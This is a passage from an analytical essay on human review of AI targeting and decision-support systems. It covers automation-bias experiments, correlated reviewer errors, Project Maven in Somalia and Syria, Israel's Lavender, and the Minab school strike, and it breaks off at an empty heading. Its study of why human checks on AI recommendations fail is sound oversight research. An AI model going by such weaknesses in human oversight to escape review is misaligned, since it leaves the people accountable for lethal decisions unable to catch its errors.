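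The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four out of nine, which should have produced about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it must include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

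### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger military experiment that used a different method, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he co-authored that appears to be the same one. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but more detailed information removed the gap. He and his co-authors found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

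This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a computer recommends, but much weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the study measured how willingly people approved strikes. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Officers who can't tell right from wrong recommendations and approve 90% of them will approve 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. If they distrust the software and approve only 70%, they will approve 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Fewer innocent people die, but one strike in five is still a mistake. Explanations that restore the officers' trust would also bring back the four extra wrong strikes, unless they help officers tell which recommendations are wrong.

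An Australian experiment did vary whether the software was right. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 officer cadets to guard a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips in which a stranger approached with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions. With only 81 cadets, a small effect could easily have gone undetected, but a shift as large as the one Holbrook's robot caused would probably have shown up.

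Software also brought little benefit in undersea threat detection. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that people used automatic cues to possible targets, but the cues did not improve alert participants' detection or classification. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

Other researchers have asked military personnel about their trust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants doubted that a robot could give moral advice, and none reported following it blindly. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers at two US war colleges trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal and humans kept some control. Such answers show that officers are wary in principle, but not what they do when the software disagrees with them, and people can be swayed by advice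 without noticing.

One likely reason for the conflicting results is how much the reviewer could see. The Australian cadets could look at the stranger's hands while the label was on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. Identifying a militant resembles both tasks, since the video may clearly show a rifle but not which side its owner is on. The reviewer therefore has little evidence of his own for challenging the software's judgment about the person's allegiance.

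### Experts with the evidence in front of them

Being able to see the evidence is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

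| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers were professionals doing their own job, and they could see the scan themselves. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Experience also doesn't help with every kind of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

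The ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a classifier can therefore weaken the human check on it. If software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 4% of cases end in error. If engineers cut the software's error rate to 5% but reviewers, now more trusting, catch only 20% of the remaining errors, 4% of cases still end in error.

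People may follow another person's advice just as readily as a machine's. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 online participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. They received advice that they believed came either from an AI or from people, and half of it was wrong. On average, they followed 30.3 of 40 correct recommendations and 17.3 of 40 wrong ones, with no significant difference between the two sources.

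Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, relying on it more when it was right. This seems too generous. Without advice, people get about 67% of such faces right, so someone who ignored the advice would still have agreed with about 27 of the correct recommendations and 13 of the wrong ones. The advice therefore shifted about four answers in 40 whether it was right or wrong. Participants did not distinguish good advice from bad, and their overall accuracy of 66% was no better than without advice.

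### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

Organisations often respond to the risk of error by adding another reviewer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 people and each of two reviewers misses 10% of such errors. The first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second reviewer catches 90 of those and 10 errors (1%) get through. If both reviewers miss exactly the same cases, all 100 (10%) get through.

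Most real pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 10%, 3.25% of the errors get through at a correlation of 0.25, and 5.5% get through at a correlation of 0.5. An organisation that assumes independence would expect 1% whatever the correlation.

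Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share the same evidence. Suppose that in 900 of the 1,000 cases the file contains a clue any careful reviewer would notice, and in the other 100 the file is misleading, for instance because the suspect has given his phone to his brother. Both reviewers will miss those 100, and so will anyone else who sees only the file. Someone who talks to the brother's employer may catch the mistake. The extra screeners on the night of the Uruzgan strike all watched the same video, while the Pakistani officers who knew about the meeting at Datta Khel had information that no camera could supply. A second reviewer with different evidence can catch more mistakes than one whose errors are independent of the first's, if he tends to catch what the first one misses.

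People who see the machine's classification first also no longer judge independently. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was 37 to 60 percentage points lower when the software's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If their errors had been independent of the software's, the share would have been about the same in both cases, assuming the scans were equally difficult.

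The order of a list can influence a reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the possible matches from a fingerprint database before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. Pearson and colleagues add that examiners using these systems wrongly accept more prints near the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those lower down. An analyst working through a ranked list of phones, like the one the NSA produced in Pakistan, could easily do the same.

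*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used a classifier for a year may therefore no longer provide an independent check, even if he reviews the next file without seeing the classifier's score.

### Remedies

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's is a sensible safeguard, but it does not reliably stop them from deferring to the machine. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports a steep fall in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong, cites preliminary evidence that this step reduces reliance on bad advice. But Holbrook's participants all recorded an answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. An organisation that keeps these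 first answers can at least count how often the software changed someone's mind, and in which direction.

*ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on software for investigating computer intrusions, warns that delaying the machine's advice may lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little. Its design presents evidence for and against each explanation without recommending one. At Uruzgan, a similar display might have shown the commander both the suspected weapons and the screeners' view that the convoy was leaving, but only if somebody had entered the evidence against an attack, and that evidence got lost that night.

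Telling people how reliable the software is seems to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared people who learned the AI's error rate, its rate of correct answers, or neither, and concluded that warnings make people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the aircraft survey, however, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about two percentage points. The West Point cadets responded more to such descriptions, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgment, which it would be in real life, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often.

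A reviewer also cannot tell from a general error rate which recommendations to doubt. A separate probability for each case would be more useful, provided the cases marked 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. Developers can check this for mammograms, but seldom for suspected militants.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training made 32 intelligence analysts better at a related task, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. That skill would protect them against forged evidence, but not necessarily against a wrong recommendation based on genuine evidence.

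An organisation could also slip cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, as all these experimenters did. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is about 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 19% to 31%. If two reviewers judge the same planted cases separately, the number that both miss shows directly how independent their judgments are. A military already has some suitable material, such as the video from Uruzgan, where investigators later established who was in the vehicles. The planted cases would have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise them. Errors that became public are an unusual sample, so a reviewer who catches those might still miss others.

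### What simulated stakes leave out

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that participants may agree with an AI more readily because they face no consequences for errors, in which case these experiments exaggerate automation bias. But real stakes can also make people more likely to follow the machine, because an officer who overrides a correct warning may be blamed for the deaths of his own troops, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can say that the system supported his decision. Fatigue and pressure from commanders could add to this, so it isn't clear whether trained reviewers in a war would do better or worse than students.

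The experiments were also short, and the advice in many of them was wrong about half the time. A working system would presumably be wrong far less often, and its users might review thousands of recommendations over several months. Experiments with ten or twelve rounds cannot show how carefully someone would check a recommendation after hundreds that appeared correct. The West Point and Australian participants were cadets who had not yet served as officers, and none of the experiments reproduced a chain of command in which one person sees the video, another sees the score and a third gives the order.

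Almost all of these experiments tested whether people accept or reject a recommendation. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's choices before he knows there is a choice to make. If software filters out the report that a gathering is a mine negotiation, even a careful reviewer will see only a group of men near a known militant. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure the errors people make when a system fails to alert them. To find those errors, a reviewer would have to look through material the software had left out, which none of these experiments asked anyone to do.

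## The record of AI targeting systems since 2017

Each participant in these experiments reviewed fewer than a hundred recommendations. Militaries have used AI targeting software in wars for about nine years, but the public record of the results consists only of one before-and-after comparison of strikes, investigations of a few attacks, and anonymous accounts by people who used the software or reviewed its failures.

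### What the software does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon attempt to automate the watching of drone video. Contractors trained computer-vision models on many images and video clips, and the military then ran them on live feeds to mark objects such as vehicles. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and that the data company Palantir replaced it.

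An object detector marks whatever resembles the objects in its training images. It may correctly mark a truck without showing whether the driver is a fighter or a farmer. Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar images. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the first models had less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. The 30% figure could mean that the models missed more than 70% of real objects, or that more than 70% of their marks were wrong and analysts had to discard them.

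People can also fool a detector deliberately. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a separate product, to bring many kinds of data together on one screen. In the 2026 war with Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, picked out the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

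Its main selling point is speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the former head of the US agency that runs Maven said a team of 20 using both products had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a team can process targets much faster without getting any better at telling which of them are legitimate.

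Israel's Lavender reportedly scored people by their resemblance to known militants. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario with technical notes, calls this kind of software risk profiling and explains that it can use decision trees to combine phone records, social media and other data. Lavender therefore closely resembles the NSA's courier classifier, unlike Maven, whose computer vision does roughly the job of the screeners at Uruzgan. The Maven Smart System does part of the job of a command post.

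### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision reached US forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars of the time.

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures from the version of the analysis in The Intercept. The deaths per strike follow from them:

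| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher rate, and one or two strikes could explain all of them. The strike at Datta Khel killed about 40 people.

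The samples are also too small to show whether the share of strikes that harmed civilians changed. About nine of 64 strikes did so (one in seven), compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to Maven, because the rules changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept's article itself lists these changes, along with greater use of private contractors.

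Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reading, but the data also don't show that Maven failed to reduce it. If the looser rules had raised deaths per strike by 65% and the software had cut them by 20%, the result would have been the same 32% rise. Separating the two effects would require comparing strikes made under the same rules with and without the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

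Official casualty figures would not have helped. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. In its internal documents, the command tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or injured. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counts 106 acknowledged strikes there this year by December 3. The command has stopped sharing even its casualty estimates, so anyone who wants to know whether the software now in use has made a difference will have to rely on outside counts.

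### Barisha, and strikes that nobody can link to software

One attack that investigators can connect to Maven took place in Syria in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends in the village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound.

Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) takes its account of Maven's role from Manson's book, which revealed that role only this year. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second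 review after the US broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results.

The software succeeded at object detection because it found a real vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was a person's decision to treat the vehicle as a threat.

A better detector can therefore lead to more wrongful deaths even if its users judge no worse than before. If a commander mistakes one harmless vehicle in 50 for a threat, he will order one wrong attack when his observers show him 50 harmless vehicles and two when software shows him 100. The same software might also detect a family walking towards a target in time to stop a strike.

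The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, shows how hard it is to find out whether software contributed to a strike. On the night of February 2, 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres away. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that computer vision had helped identify threats. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

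Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part in the strike. A spokesperson said there was "no indication" that it had, but also that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Given the second answer, the first is little evidence that AI wasn't used, since an investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's casualty assessments and found that none examined the technology used to select the target.

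Al-Rawi may also have been a bystander near a correctly identified target. If so, a complete record could show that Maven contributed to the strike without showing that it made an error.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

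The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Longreads (2024) quotes the passage in which one source says that officers often acted only as a "rubber stamp". They typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to check that the person Lavender had marked was male.

When the officers gave an error rate of 10%, they presumably meant that about 10% of the people on the list did not belong there, which is a precision of 90%. On a list of 37,000, that is about 3,700 people. They could not have meant that Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of everyone who was not a militant, because Gaza had about two million people and the list would have contained nearly 200,000 innocent people.

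This also gives a rough false alarm rate. If the list included 3,700 of nearly two million non-militants, the rate was about 0.2%, almost the same as the 0.18% of the NSA's first random forest. Yet at the NSA's rate, at most about 1% of the phones flagged in Pakistan would have belonged to couriers, even if there were 1,000 of them. The difference comes from the base rate. On the officers' figures, at least one person in 60 in Gaza was a militant, whereas 1,000 couriers would have been one in 55,000 of the selectors the NSA searched.

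A list that is 90% accurate on average can be less accurate near the cut-off. If the 30,000 highest-scoring names were right 95% of the time and the next 7,000 were right 69% of the time, the whole list would still be about 90% accurate. An army that wants more targets can lower the cut-off, but the names it adds will probably be right less often than the average suggests.

The accuracy figure also depends on the labels. Fortune reports that the dataset included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the developers had labelled these rescuers as militants, the system would have learned to score other rescuers highly, and a test against the same labels would not have revealed the mistake.

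Confirming that a target is male would catch some errors, such as a militant's phone that his wife was using, but not cases in which Lavender had flagged the wrong man. The length of the list helps explain the 20-second reviews. One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at that speed, but would need about 18 years of full-time work at an hour per name. The army could still have assigned more reviewers or approved fewer targets.

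In its response to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts this response with the officers' claims and notes that the military rejects "outright" the idea that its tools serve a policy of mass killing.

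The IDF and the officers directly contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people, but not necessarily on human review. The IDF stated that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Both can be true if people ignored the directives. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and the army has not published the logs that would show how long each review took.

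The debate has since moved on to combining such systems with facial recognition. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, notes that the technology can establish who someone is but not whether the law protects them. It could correct some cases in which the wrong man was carrying a target's phone, but not those in which a rescue worker was listed by mistake.

### The school in Minab

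On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published in March, a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible.

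The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US military intelligence had for years classified its site as part of that force's facilities. The attack was not a signature strike, since no analyst watched the pupils and mistook their behaviour for that of fighters. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also hit 12 structures inside the compound. The missiles apparently went where planners had aimed them, but the school's classification was about ten years out of date.

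The change was visible in recent pictures. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, according to Air Force Times. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such old intelligence as a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

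The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account of it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an article published in September. Kalinin's Russian-language summary of that article, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), reports that a US analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used.

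If one in 500 military sites changes to civilian use each year, about 2% of target records not updated for ten years will be wrong, or 20 in a list of 1,000. A label that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can become a false positive without anyone making a new mistake.

In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July story for CNN, Cohen wrote that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

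A record that triggers an alert for being old can still be correct, so commanders may have seen many alerts for targets that were still military. If 400 of 1,000 targets carried such an alert and five of those 400 had become civilian sites, only one alert in 80 would point to a real mistake, and an officer in a hurry might well stop reading them. But if comparing each record with recent images took half an hour, 50 analysts could have rechecked all 400 in four hours.

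The pace of the campaign left little time for this. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Maven Smart System reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg article. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. The Pentagon had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

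The staff's expectation was a form of automation bias, but a different kind from the one most of the experiments tested. Staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. That inference was justified only if Maven was checking for such problems. Nobody is known to have accepted a specific recommendation from Maven that the school was a military building.

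Erfan's headline goes too far, since the officials described several failures, most of them human. Albergotti had reported the human explanation in March (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026), citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

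On the public evidence, Palantir is probably right that its software did not create the error, since the wrong label and the disconnected databases predated the war by years. But Maven may have made the error more likely to lead to a strike. With slower tools, planners could not have prepared so many targets for the first day, and staff who knew that no software was checking the records might have checked them themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was one of them, and more than 120 House Democrats have asked the Pentagon whether AI selected it.

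The US military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Within a week, the first two stages of its standard damage review had indicated that the United States hit the school. A third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that its findings, submitted in April, needed further work because the failures went back years. The Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final public account more than 120 days after the attack.

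### The case that AI can protect civilians

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI. She argues that the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. A 2022 Pentagon action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI to reduce it, but the department later abandoned the resulting policies.

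Her best evidence is the size of the problem that better identification could solve. Like Lewis, she notes that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. If software prevented a third of those errors and changed nothing else, civilian harm incidents would fall by a sixth. The researchers who studied those incidents also found that as special operations forces harmed civilians less often, more of their missions succeeded, so reducing civilian harm would not necessarily mean giving up military results.

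These findings show that reducing identification errors would be valuable, but they do not test whether AI would reduce them. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology, which it supplies, is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures neither support nor refute this claim. The Swedish mammography trial is much better evidence that software can help experts interpret images, though its researchers could follow up patients to find out who had cancer.

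Moore, the Central Command technology chief, told Bloomberg after the 2024 strikes that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". Whether that speed helps civilians depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If software prepares a target file in one minute instead of an hour, an analyst could spend the other 59 minutes looking for evidence that the target is civilian. At Minab, commanders used the time to strike more targets.

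The error at Minab is also one that software might prevent. The 2019 note, the satellite images and the school's website all contradicted the military's label, and a computer can check thousands of records against such sources without fatigue. According to Erfan, Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

The military could measure how well this works by planting errors, such as labeling known schools as military sites, and counting how many the software flags. Schools make good test cases because it is much easier to establish that a building is a school than that a man is not a militant. Testers would also need to run the software on real bases, because a program that flagged every target as doubtful would catch every school, but commanders would soon ignore it.

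## Rules, sign-offs and outside review

US rules have always required a person to approve a drone strike, and for named targets in Yemen and Somalia they once required a long series of approvals ending with the president. Whether the people approving a strike could catch a mistake depended on what they saw before they approved it and what they learned afterwards.

### Who signed, and what they saw

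The leaked Pentagon study of JSOC's operations in Yemen and Somalia includes a May 2013 slide showing the approval chain. The Intercept explains that officials first put a person on the target list and later gave separate permission to fire at him.

| Stage | Who took part | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | JSOC's Task Force 48-4 and other intelligence agencies | Intercepts, informants' reports and video |
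| Approving the target | The regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary, the president's senior security advisers and their deputies, then the president | The file, condensed into a profile called a "baseball card" |
| Approving the strike | The regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA station chief and the host government | Two forms of intelligence that the target was present, and their own knowledge of the country |

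Obama approved each target but not each strike. His approval gave JSOC 60 days to act. Anyone at the last stage could stop an attack, a rule written on the slide as "One Disagrees = STOP".

Many reviewers signed off at the middle stage, but they apparently all relied on the same file, so they would tend to miss the same mistakes. Senior officials or their lawyers may have asked for more than the card, but the slide does not show that they did.

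The last stage brought in people outside the task force, such as ambassadors and local officials, who might have heard that a gathering was a wedding or a negotiation. That kind of information was missing at Datta Khel. In practice, host governments' involvement varied. A former senior Yemeni official told The Intercept that the US "almost never" coordinated strikes with President Ali Abdullah Saleh, though it often did with his successor. Somalia's security minister said that notice sometimes came only during the operation, and that he knew of no case in which Somali officials had objected.

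When the 60-day limit expired, analysts had to rebuild the case from the start, according to a former senior special operations officer, so JSOC could not act on a ten-year-old label like the one at Minab. But a deadline also gives a task force a reason to shoot before time runs out.

Most of the people killed probably never had a baseball card. At the end of June 2012, the list held 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 293 people killed by US attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012, including 55 civilians. The comparison is rough, because the list changed over time and the CIA, which reportedly had its own list, carried out some of the strikes. The study mentions surveillance in support of signature strikes in Yemen, but it is unclear who had to approve those strikes.

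### What "near certainty" covered

In May 2013, the White House published guidelines for lethal operations away from conventional battlefields. A strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to the American people", and capture had to be infeasible.

The Pentagon study describes weaker rules than the guidelines, although it may predate them. They require near certainty that the target is present but only a low estimate of civilian harm, and the target need only threaten a US "interest or personnel". A National Security Council spokesperson would not explain the differences.

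Even the stronger version depends on who counts as a non-combatant. If analysts mistake five farmers in a house for fighters, they can be nearly certain that no civilian will die and be wrong about all five. The standard also fails when surveillance cannot detect the people the standard is meant to protect. Two hostages died this way in January 2015, despite what the White House called "near certainty" and "near continuous surveillance".

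The guidelines did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", so a president could remove the standard by reclassifying a place, as Trump reportedly did for parts of Somalia in March 2017. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that strikes went ahead that would not have before. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* counts 14 US airstrikes in Somalia in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. According to Bolduc, any military-age man was a legitimate target if observers saw him with suspected members of the militant group al-Shabab in a place the US classed as supportive of the group. This rule combines two signatures that Heller considered inadequate.

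Later that year Trump replaced Obama's guidelines with looser ones that left more decisions to commanders. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the rules for some countries still required near certainty that no women or children would die, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. The lower standard gave men less protection before anyone had looked at what a particular man was doing. Biden restored the near-certainty standard in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened the rules again in early 2025.

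### Certainty that nobody scores

The 2013 guidelines did not attach a number to near certainty, and there is no public sign that anyone counted how often near-certain judgments proved wrong. By contrast, anyone can check a weather forecaster's 90% chances of rain by counting whether it rains on about nine of every ten such days.

Suppose near certainty means 99%. If officials make 500 such judgments, about five should be wrong. If an audit finds 50 errors, the officials were right only 90% of the time. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%, investigators would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen strikes and find no errors. For an error rate below 5%, they would need about 60 strikes with no errors. The government counted 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities in seven years, so it could have tested the 5% standard easily, but the 1% standard only by investigating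 most of its strikes.

A threshold can change behaviour even if nobody measures whether it is met. The rise in US strikes in Somalia after 2017 suggests that the "near certainty" standard had been holding commanders back, though Trump's officials may simply have wanted more attacks. The phrase works as an instruction to be more careful than "reasonable certainty" would require. But a commander can't use it to measure how careful he is being, and if he never hears about his mistakes, he has no reason to change his idea of what near certainty feels like.

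### Official casualty figures

In July 2016, Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals of strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities, including those caused by the CIA. The 2016 figures listed 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. Even if these figures are accurate, the true rate of strikes that kill non-combatants could be as high as about one in ten, because 53 strikes is a small sample.

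The government published no such figures for 2017, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the reporting requirement but left the rest of the order in force. His administration called the requirement superfluous because Congress had ordered the Pentagon to publish its own yearly report on civilian casualties. But the Pentagon's report covers only military operations, so the public lost the only regular official figures that included CIA strikes.

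In 2022, after years of reporting on civilian deaths, the Pentagon adopted a plan to track, investigate and reduce them. Congress mandated a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the same year. According to ProPublica, targeting teams were to include specialists in preventing civilian harm. This addressed a weakness seen at Uruzgan, where nobody in the drone crew was specifically assigned to prevent false alarms.

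The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in breach of federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* adds that officials had proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leaders that they had "completely defunded" the program and were breaking the law. Some of the problems date from the Biden administration. Just Security notes that many of the findings match research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict on how that administration carried out the plan.

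The military had also stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. On the day the findings came out, the top US commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The inspector general had pointed out that the database could be used for this, according to The Intercept (2026). The former head of harm assessments at the center still called the inspector general's report a "whitewash".

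Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, the same year it carried out at least 124 airstrikes in Somalia, almost double its previous record. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) also cites a Guardian investigation into undeclared strikes by the United Arab Emirates from a base in Somalia that it shares with US forces. One of these strikes reportedly killed two men collecting frankincense. Even if the US fully resumed reporting, its reports would not necessarily cover such deaths.

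### The Yemen admissions

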